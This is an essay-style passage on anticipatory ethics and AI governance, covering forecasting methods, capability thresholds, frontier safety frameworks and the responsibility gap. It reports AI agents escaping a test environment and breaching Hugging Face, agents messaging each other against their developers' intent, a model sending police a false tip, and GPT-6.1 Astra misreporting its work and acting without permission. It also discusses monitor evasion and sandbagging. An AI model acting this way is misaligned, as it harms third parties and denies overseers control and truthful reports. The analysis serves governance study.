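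Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource and doesn't want it wasted on incredible futures. Lazar denies that attention is a fixed quantity and points out that some future harms may be worse than present ones. Lazar may be right about public debate, but Nordmann's point is hard to avoid in a company, where an assessor with 100 hours who spends 60 on next year's agent has 40 left for this year's. She can reduce the conflict by starting with measures that help with both, such as a secure log and a spending limit in the payment system, which will catch some errors by either agent. A measure that makes sense only for an agent nobody has built needs much stronger evidence.

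### What algorithmic discrimination can show

Lazar's main example of successful anticipation is algorithmic discrimination. When companies and public bodies began to use machine learning in decisions about people, researchers showed that careless use would disadvantage minorities. They also proposed ways to reduce the bias and opposed using systems that nobody could fix. Lazar thinks the harm so far has been smaller than readers of that research might reasonably have feared, and he gives the researchers much of the credit.

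We can't rerun the past decade without those researchers to see whether their warnings made a difference. Companies may have listened to them, the early fears may have been exaggerated, or existing laws against discrimination may already have deterred the worst uses. The harm may also be larger than it looks, because rejected job applicants seldom find out how a program ranked them.

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for three companies' software that guessed people's gender from photographs. The worst program misclassified nearly 35% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini tested the software again for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the three companies had reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Software from two companies that the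 first study had not covered misclassified 23% and 31% of darker-skinned women.

The comparison suggests that publishing the results changed the products, although the two groups of companies may have differed in other ways. All of this software was already on sale, so the comparison is evidence for correcting a technology early rather than for judging it before it exists.

A forecast that leads people to prevent a harm will look wrong afterwards. For this reason, Katzman and colleagues would judge a team by how it made its predictions and what it did about them, not by whether they came true. This is fair to people who prevent harm, but it also gives an excuse to anyone who raises a false alarm. The manufacturer could get better evidence by introducing a new safeguard at one factory a few months before the other. If order-splitting falls only at the first factory, the safeguard probably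 caused the drop. But this comparison would be almost useless for a leak that happens once in ten years.

### Three levels and four steps

The philosopher Philip Brey is more optimistic about forecasting than Collingridge was. In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, Brey (2012) treats uncertainty as a major problem for the field and argues that only sound forecasting and futures studies can overcome it. He sorts the ethical questions into three levels: the technology, the artefacts people build with it and the applications they find for those artefacts.

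The invented bid shows why an assessor might want all three. The technology is the language model, which can produce plausible false statements. The artefact is an agent that can email such a statement to a supplier and act on her reply. The application is buying parts from small firms that can't check what a rival has offered. Researchers knew about the false statements years before anyone sold purchasing agents, but only somebody who knows this market would see why such a statement could cost a supplier £900.

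Katzman and colleagues concentrate on what a team should do with its findings. They divide anticipation into four steps:

- planning, in which the team decides whom to involve, what to examine and how it will respond
- foresight
- action and governance, in which the team reduces the risks it has found and prepares for harm it can't prevent
- evaluation of how well the process worked

One hypothetical example is a chatbot for US veterans waiting to see a counsellor. A team that looks only for technical faults might check whether the chatbot gives bad advice. A broader team might foresee that the department would use high usage to justify cutting in-person counselling. The team could then ask for a commitment against such cuts before the trial begins, and later track whether veterans' access to care has changed.

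### Asking experts, and asking simulated ones

Experts who discuss the future as a group often follow the most confident member. The Delphi method reduces this problem. Each expert answers the same questions separately, reads an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise her own. An engineer, a supplier, a lawyer and a buyer could each estimate how often the purchasing agent will mislead someone in its first year. If the supplier's figure is still much higher than the others in the last round, the manufacturer should find out why before averaging the estimates.

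Another method, the Futures Wheel, is better for finding effects that nobody has listed. Participants write the new technology in the middle of a page and ask what would happen next, then ask the same question about each answer. For example, if the purchasing agent handles all small orders, the buyer stops speaking to small suppliers, and two rounds later nobody at the factory knows which of them could deliver in an emergency.

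People tend to be bad at following such chains very far. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could help. They chose four products at different stages of development: a chatbot companion, a kind of product in wide use; an AI toy; a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative; and an app, still only a concept, that would match people who want to die with providers of assisted dying.

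For each product, six copies of GPT-4.1 mini worked through three rounds of a Futures Wheel without seeing one another's answers. Each copy had a different attitude to AI, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic". (In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90% of the final consequences were risks.) The models then sorted their results into risks and benefits, and another model removed the duplicates. Fröhling and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times per product. On average, a run for the toy produced 86 consequences, with 27 distinct risks among them. A run for the griefbot produced 110 consequences, with 47 distinct risks.

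For comparison, 42 experts and 42 members of the public did the same exercise individually, some with optional help from AI. Other experts then rated the risks without knowing who or what had produced them. They judged 93% of the models' risks to be systemic, meaning they could spread widely through society. The researchers also interviewed seven specialists, who put the share at about 75%. The share was usually much lower for people working without AI, falling to 12% for the experts' griefbot risks. The exception was the death app, where all the experts' risks were rated systemic. The raters found the risks people produced less original than the models' but more likely and more severe.

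The specialists also raised concerns that the models had missed. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was harming her, and whether the school or the police would hear about it. Others mentioned children's grief when a company discontinues a toy, and the electronic waste. The specialists rejected some of the risks the models had generated as too vague or as true of any AI product. Another specialist doubted that griefbots could cause "a collapse of social cohesion".

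Fröhling and colleagues conclude that people should use models to widen the search and judge the results themselves. This seems a sensible way to start a list. Their further claim, that foresight can begin before a technology is mature, goes beyond the evidence, because they compared ratings only with other ratings, not with actual outcomes. The prompts also told the models to write about effects on society at large, in terms adapted from an EU code of practice, so some of the difference in the "systemic" scores may come from wording. For example, "Critical thinking skills decline systemically among youth" sounds more systemic than a mother's worry about her son, even if both describe the same problem.

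None of the four products resembles the purchasing agent, which sends emails and spends money. The manufacturer could still try the procedure in an afternoon, then give the list to a supplier and ask what is missing.

### How well people have forecast AI's abilities

One of the best-known measures of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

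We can test the older trend on later models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 followed nine months later. If the horizon doubled every seven months, Opus 4.5 would have reached 60 × 2^(9/7), or about 146 minutes. METR measured 320 minutes. In March 2026 it lowered its recent values by up to 20%, but the full correction would still leave 256 minutes. The faster trend would have given about 500 minutes, which is too high.

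Over a three-year contract, doubling every seven months would multiply the horizon by about 35, while doubling every 89 days would multiply it by about 5,000. The directors can reasonably expect the vendor's models to handle much longer tasks, but they can't get a useful number for 2029 from this chart.

METR's measure has other limits. It mostly uses software tasks with clear criteria for success, and a purchasing agent that got half its orders right would be useless. METR considers its results unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level when METR tested it in 2026. The horizon also measures ability, not tendency, so it can't show whether an agent able to plan for weeks would use that time to bypass its buyer.

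Individual forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Vallor expected around 2018 that most AI agents would stay single-purpose for another decade or two, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would take control of its Zero Energy network. AI advanced faster than both expected. But the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, and hospitals are still training them.

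Nordmann quotes another forecast that proved too optimistic. Patients using brain–computer interfaces had gone from sending 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about five letters, a few years later. According to the minutes of a workshop, they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. In 2023, researchers reported that a woman with an implant had communicated at 62 words a minute, against roughly 160 in ordinary conversation. Because the implant decoded her attempts to speak, Nordmann's doubts about machines that read thoughts still stand.

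Some long-range forecasts are fairly accurate. Croy recounts that in 1979 the philosopher Patrick Suppes expected computers to teach students through Socratic dialogue by 2020 or shortly afterwards. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and although people may disagree about how good a tutor it is, Suppes was close on both the ability and the date. These examples are ones that people happened to remember, so they don't show whether forecasts about AI are usually too high or too low.

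### What earlier texts foresaw about the incidents of 2026

Much of what went wrong in 2026 had already appeared in print. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) described systems that meet the literal terms of a goal without achieving what people wanted. In one example, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

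OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes an incident closer to the later break-ins. During a cybersecurity exercise, the software the model was supposed to attack failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured part of the test system, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the secret text. OpenAI called the behaviour benign, but noted that the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible.

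Chan and colleagues warned in 2023 about harm to people whom developers hadn't considered. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) used scenarios about electricity grids and social welfare to examine how risks can emerge when AI agents interact.

| Kind of failure | Earlier text | What happened in 2026 | What the text did not predict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent leaves a faulty exercise to reach its goal | *o1 System Card* | OpenAI's agents, many of them with impossible tasks, broke into Hugging Face | The victim, and the agents' false belief about how OpenAI would score them |
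| Risks emerge from agents that interact | *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* | About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged messages | That this would happen in a developer's own tests |
| A system harms people nobody had considered | Chan and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip | The police, the murder case or the practice task that led to the tip |

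The earlier texts therefore got several general kinds of failure right, but not the route, the victim or the date. For some purposes that is enough. A developer who had read about o1 didn't need to know who the victim might be to have good reason to check, before every exercise, that the model couldn't reach anything outside it. The set-up mistakes behind Anthropic's breaches came well after OpenAI published its account, so in those cases acting on the warning was harder than foreseeing the problem. The Hugging Face case is less clear, because OpenAI had isolated its models and they got past the controls.

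These matches can seem more impressive than they are, because we chose the texts after we knew what had happened. Suppose a report lists 20 loosely worded dangers, and each has an independent 10% chance of matching some event in the next year by luck. The chance that at least one will seem to come true is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A fair count would also include warnings that no event has matched so far. For example, a model blackmailed an employee in Anthropic's 2025 experiment, but neither the break-ins nor the false tip involved blackmail.

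The assessor can avoid most of this problem by writing down her predictions before the vendor installs the next model, each with a probability, a deadline and a description of what would count as it coming true. For example, she might give a 30% chance that the agent finds a way round its weekly spending limit within six months. Once the outcome is known, she subtracts the result (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't) from her probability and squares the difference. She scores 0.49 if the agent finds a way and 0.09 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, so if her average over 20 predictions is worse than that, the directors should give her forecasts little weight. She can't score a prediction like "the agent may behave unexpectedly", so she should rewrite it to be specific enough that somebody could show it was wrong.

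## Safeguards that take effect when a system reaches a set level

The directors don't know when an agent will be able to plan for weeks, and the two published trends in task length give very different dates. They can still decide now how they will respond by making a conditional commitment, which is a promise to apply specific safeguards if a system reaches a specific level.

Since 2023, AI companies have promised to apply safeguards when a system reaches a set level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three companies' policies and finds that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's safeguards can't manage the risks.

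### The parts of the promise

To be usable, a promise like the one about reviewing the agent's open plans every Monday needs six parts.

| Part | For the purchasing agent |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | The model resumes an old plan more than 10% of the time |
| Test | 200 runs in a copy of the purchasing system, each with a simulated week's gap |
| Safety margin | The firm acts at 12 resumed plans in 200 (6%) |
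| Response | The buyer reviews all open plans every Monday |
| Decision-maker | A named director whose bonus doesn't depend on the agent's savings |
| Review date | Every six months, and whenever the vendor changes the model |

The margin allows for tests that give a low result by chance. A model that truly resumes 10% of its plans would resume about 20 in 200 runs, but there is roughly a 2% chance that it would resume fewer than 12. With only 50 runs, the firm would have to act at two resumed plans, or 4%, to keep the chance of missing such a model to about 3%.

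AI companies are often vague about what they will do when a system reaches a set level. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In AI they found a loosely defined condition, "possibly followed by a loosely defined risk mitigation action". The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, sets numerical limits. An operator must show that the chance of reactor failure is below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and that the chance of a large release of radiation is below one in a million. In a country with 100 reactors, the first limit would mean an average of one failure a century.

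The nuclear figures are levels of risk, while most AI thresholds are levels of ability. Engineers can estimate a reactor's failure rate from the failure rates of its pumps and valves. Nobody can yet do the same for an AI agent, so a developer who knows that a model has reached a threshold still doesn't know how often it will do harm.

Who decides on these safeguards also matters. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Some companies have set up separate ethics boards. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that such a board might veto or delay a release if it has the power to do so. The paper cites the ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, as an example of one without that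 power. Nine of its eleven members resigned after Axon announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board.

### How far below the danger level to set the trigger

Suppose the directors are worried about an agent that can complete tasks a skilled person would need 40 hours to do. The length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every four months, and the firm needs three months to prepare its safeguards. In three months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. The firm therefore has to set the trigger for starting its preparations at 40 ÷ 1.7, or roughly 24 hours. If it waited until the agent reached 40 hours, the agent could handle tasks of about 67 hours by the time the safeguards were ready.

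In general, the calculation is

trigger = level of concern ÷ (2^(t/d) × e)

Here *t* is the time between the agent passing the trigger and the safeguards being ready, *d* is the doubling time, and *e* is the factor by which the test may read too low. A faster trend, a longer gap between tests or a noisier test all lower the trigger.

| What changes | Trigger |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 24 hours |
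| Task length doubles every 89 days | 20 hours |
| The firm tests only every two months, so it may notice two months late | 17 hours |
| The test may show only two thirds of the true figure | 16 hours |
| Tests every two months that may show only two thirds | 11 hours |

Using the 89-day trend as well lowers the last figure to about 8 hours. But a wide margin can put safeguards in place before they are needed. If the firm sets the trigger at 11 hours and the test turns out to be accurate and prompt, the agent won't reach 40 hours for another seven months. The safeguards will have been ready for four of those months, and the buyer may have spent that time checking plans that didn't need checking.

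The trigger must also be within the range that the test can measure reliably. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so a firm relying on them could not tell whether an agent had passed a 24-hour trigger.

The calculation assumes that ability grows smoothly, but the firm receives it in jumps. Suppose the vendor installs a new model every four months and each one doubles the task length. A model that handles 23-hour tasks would fall just short of the 24-hour trigger, and the next would immediately handle 46-hour tasks. The firm could lower the trigger to 20 hours, but a better solution is a contract that lets it test each new model before switching to it and keep the old one until the firm's safeguards are ready. It then doesn't have to forecast the trend.

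### Goal-directed behaviour in the current frameworks

The companies have set their firmest thresholds for what people could do with a model, such as making a biological weapon, and have been much more tentative about what a model might pursue by itself.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* included levels for instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which intermediate steps would serve a goal. The company wanted to detect when this ability could let a model undermine human control without extra safeguards. It described the levels as exploratory and illustrative, and gave them no explicit criteria for acceptable risk.

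Google DeepMind (2025) later added a note to its announcement of that version, introducing "tracked capability levels" from 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, explains that these levels prompt assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In the new version of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, the chapter on misalignment and AI research replaces the levels for instrumental reasoning with a tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness". Google has therefore moved its attention from planning towards concealment. Concealment is probably easier to test, but a model can plan harmful steps without hiding them.

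OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two levels, High and Critical, which apply to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) put long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test) into separate "research categories". The company was still developing tests for these behaviours, and no amount of them triggered a set response.

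OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and EU rules, defines three tiers for loss of control. A tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow scenarios, with heavy prompting. A tier 2 model does long, complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can no longer reliably establish whether it is evading control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts on self-improvement.

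Anthropic's 2025 policy required an argument as the safeguard. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes the company's promise to develop "an affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, according to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy page.

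Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, signatories define measurable risk tiers for loss of control and three other dangers. The tiers are based on model capabilities, and signatories may also include propensities. Signatories also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

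That forecast is useful because a conditional commitment alone gives no warning that the condition is near. If a developer gives a date, others can also check later whether it was right. OpenAI's governance framework, which serves as its public summary under the Code, gives no dates for its tiers, so outsiders can't check its forecasts. The company promises to review the framework at least once a year, but if task length doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold between yearly reviews.

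### Whether anyone can see the trigger

Capability is the easier kind of trigger to observe, because testers can tell a model to do its best. Tests still show only the minimum a model can do, so OpenAI has treated a model as past a threshold when it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical, but early results were too strong to rule out that level, so the company paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

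This rule is sensible for capabilities, but companies can't apply it unchanged to propensities. Nobody can rule out that a model will deceive someone at some point, so a company that applied the rule literally would always have to have its safeguards in place. It has to set a rate of deception as the trigger instead, and the lower the rate, the more test runs it needs.

OpenAI's tiers avoid the difficulty by describing abilities. One example for tier 2 is a model that can exploit gaps in monitoring systems "if incentivized to do so". A model that could fool every monitor would meet that description even if it never tried, while one that tried every day and got caught would not, although it might do more damage in an ordinary office. The trigger for tier 3 is a failure of observation, so a company would have to discover it indirectly, for instance by planting evasions and counting how many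 its monitors miss.

One workable trigger for propensity is a comparison with the previous model. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on honesty with users about what it had and hadn't done, and on continuing tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools that might be unsafe. The manufacturer could adopt the same rule by running one test on both models and refusing the new one if it splits orders clearly more often. A series of declines, each too small to detect, could still add up to a large one, so it would help to test every new model against one fixed older model as well.

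OpenAI has since proposed a single scale for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level. The proposal would base the levels on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts how a text continues, and on other evaluations. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next word equals that of an even choice among ten words.

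Perplexity is easy to measure and gives a smooth curve, which makes it attractive for setting margins. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare perplexity values and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity also doesn't show what a model will try to do. The proposal partly makes up for this by tying the first level to whether people can still monitor the model.

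### Whether it comes early enough

In *The “big red button” is too late* (2018), Arnold and Scheutz criticised designs for an emergency stop that an AI system can't resist. They accepted for the sake of argument that such a button would work, but objected that somebody has to know when to press it. If the operator waits for bad behaviour, some of the damage is already done. To act beforehand, she needs a way of detecting what the system is about to do, which the designs they examined didn't provide.

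They also worried about what a system has learned by then. In one of their examples, a self-driving car gradually "unlearns" how to recognise pedestrians waiting at crossings, because recognising them slows it down. Pressing a button after an accident would stop the car but not explain or reverse the change.

Thresholds have the same weakness if they apply too late in a model's life. The attack on Hugging Face took place during testing, so a check before release would have come after the break-in. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI accepted that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the framework dates from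 2023.

Arnold and Scheutz propose an "ethical core", a layer beneath the system's main software that repeatedly puts the system in simulated situations and compares its decisions with principles the system can't change. The core would stay hidden so that the system couldn't learn when it was being tested. As a warning, they cite Volkswagen, whose cars emitted less pollution when their software detected an emissions test. Hiding tests is hard with current models, whose outputs often mention signs of a test. Arnold and Scheutz's case for checking a system continuously, with the stop button as a back-up, doesn't depend on the hidden core.

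OpenAI's new monitoring follows the same general idea. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the work, so the decision may take an hour. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, adds that a central control can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order.

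A response within an hour would have been fast enough to prevent the Hugging Face breach in July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the records of that incident, its new monitoring system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result somewhat overstates the system's performance, because OpenAI built it after studying the incident. A better test came on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet through a faulty network setting. The system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But an agent that sends a false statement to a supplier does its damage in seconds, so the safeguard against that kind of harm has to be in place before the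 agent acts.

### Whether the company keeps its promise

Anthropic's policy used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

There is a reasonable case for such an exception. If one developer stops and an equally capable rival carries on, a dangerous model still gets built, and the more careful company has less say in how people use it. OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a milder exception, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

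But the exception applies when the race is close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Two equally advanced developers could both reach a threshold, and each could cite the other as its reason to continue. Each also judges for itself how large its lead is. By contrast, in the older industries in Behrens and Özcan's comparison, an outside body checks whether a company has kept to its limits.

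The AI policy publication Transformer was premature in headlining its report on Anthropic's change *The end of voluntary pauses*, since OpenAI held back work four times in the next seven months.

| What OpenAI held back | What prompted it | Had it fixed the trigger in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Astra work without stricter security, from August | It could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity | Yes |
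| Two weeks of training on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | The Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra | Partly |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days in September | A model in training reached the internet | Only for the run concerned |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception and more unauthorised action than its predecessor | It named no set level |

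Only the first of these clearly shows a conditional commitment taking effect. OpenAI made the other decisions mostly in response to events. That is to its credit, but outsiders could not have predicted those decisions and can't tell what would lead to the next one. Reaching a threshold also doesn't keep a model off the market for long. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. It began releasing Astra two days later, with safeguards.

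OpenAI said it slowed down because it needed time to meet its own standards for monitoring, alignment and security. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. These are real sacrifices. The cancelled release is weaker evidence that OpenAI would keep its promises at the expense of sales, because a model that misleads its users about what it has done is also a bad product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, and the company hopes to train later models from the same base.

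Some critics were not satisfied. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi praised the cancellation but also quoted Sean Heelan's complaint that OpenAI assumes training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks other businesses are entitled to a guarantee, before any such training takes place, that it will not interfere with them. Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its guardrails.

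Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, the company said the delay had nothing to do with any safety incident. Anthropic had given up its pledge, so a company can evidently pause without a written promise, and its change of policy shows that such a promise doesn't guarantee a pause. OpenAI, which says it paused without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable rules, now argues for shared standards because they would let cautious companies keep developing without falling behind.

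The manufacturer can make its own promise harder to break by setting up the payment system so that the agent's permissions expire whenever the vendor changes the model. Somebody then has to renew them, with the test results attached. A director who is busy or under pressure to save money would have to act to remove this safeguard, whereas she could break a promise to withdraw permissions after a bad test by doing nothing.

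### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case, like those offshore operators write, similarly reverses the default. Somebody must make an acceptable argument for continuing before work can go on, whereas a threshold lets work continue until somebody finds that the model has crossed it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a grader rewards good results.) OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than an aircraft's.

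Several of the guidelines deal directly with what a model learns to pursue. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures such as cleaning the training data so that the model earns no reward for cheating, and blocking a run if the model recognises too often that it is being tested. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, in case the model learns to hide its plans. Developers should store agents' records where nobody can alter them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside the company or by customers.

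Other safeguards concern the people in charge. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Individual vetoes are more useful if the reviewers have different information, because managers who all read the same document, written by the team that wants to proceed, may well overlook the same flaw.

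Thezvi considers the list a large improvement but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that it relies on enumerating risks, a limitation the assessors of the toy bear also ran into. He would also give board members and technical staff a veto, and would count an attempt to break a limit as an incident even if something stopped it. This last change, which amounts to recording near misses, would be easy to make.

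OpenAI has put at least part of the proposal into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and that a model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access. Its strongest models also regularly try to break out of the training environment to test whether it holds.

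A company that writes and approves its own safety case risks the same weakness as the Nimrod's safety case, whose writers assumed that the aircraft was safe. Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose first task is to examine models during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing six people at OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims about propensity, which the older thresholds largely left out: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

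Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. The assessors receive some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. If a vendor offers the manufacturer a safety case for next year's model, the directors should ask which of its claims an outsider has checked and what that outsider wasn't allowed to see.

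## Who answers for a system's acts, and whether the system itself can be wronged

Under OpenAI's proposal for training runs, the managers responsible for the training answer for each safety case. This settles who is accountable inside the developer, but not who answers to a supplier harmed by a finished agent. A standard for kettles can skip that question because, if a kettle scalds somebody, either the maker built it badly or the user was careless. It also doesn't need to cover whether throwing a kettle away wrongs the kettle.

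A system that represents outcomes and plans towards them can do things that neither its maker nor its user chose. On some moral theories, the same abilities would give it interests. A framework that leaves out who answers for the system's acts and whether the system can be wronged still settles both questions by default, because whoever suffers a loss is left to bear it and everyone treats the system as a thing.

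### The responsibility gap

If a man burns down his house with a candle, we hold him responsible, but if the candle explodes, we blame the maker. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), uses this example to show that responsibility normally follows control. An operating manual passes control from maker to operator by describing what the machine will do. Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

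1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in use will sometimes act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or prevent.
3. In those cases, it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible.
4. People won't give up such machines, because nothing simpler can do the same work.

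The result is a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and nobody can fairly answer for it. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Even a proof that average waiting times will fall does not rule out a long wait for a particular person on a particular day.

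Most of today's AI models stop learning, in this sense, when their training ends, so the second premise needs updating. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates it for agents, noting that no user, developer, deployer or third party has complete control. For the purchasing agent, the vendor trains the model, the manufacturer writes the instructions, and suppliers write the emails the agent reads.

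Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, considers whether the machine itself could be responsible for its acts. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, with no error in its targeting or its orders. Its programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. We hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target, but this aircraft, unlike a shell, chooses its targets. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to act outside his commander's control but too young to be held responsible for what he does.

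Matthias thinks society has to accept learning machines and find a way to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a "mirage". It argues that an AI system cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it remains with the designers, deployers and operators. But sometimes no human is at fault. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a hole because a sandstorm hides the ground and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault in this case, and society bears the loss.

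Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman have a better reply in Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017). They argue that if a responsibility gap ever appears, it will be because people decided to release a machine without knowing how it would behave. The manufacturer's directors know they can't predict what their agent will write to a supplier, and they could buy a simple reordering program instead, so they are responsible for taking the risk. But taking a small risk carefully is a lesser fault than telling a lie. A supplier who hears that the firm took a reasonable risk may well feel that nobody has answered for the lie.

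People can agree to take on some of the remaining responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would use the military chain of command to identify who is responsible. A director who accepts blank-check responsibility doesn't become guilty of the agent's lie, but the supplier gets someone who must explain, apologise and pay. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) warns that such legal agreements often avoid the moral question. That is true, but a firm can honour the agreement even while the moral question is disputed.

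### Risky agents without intentions

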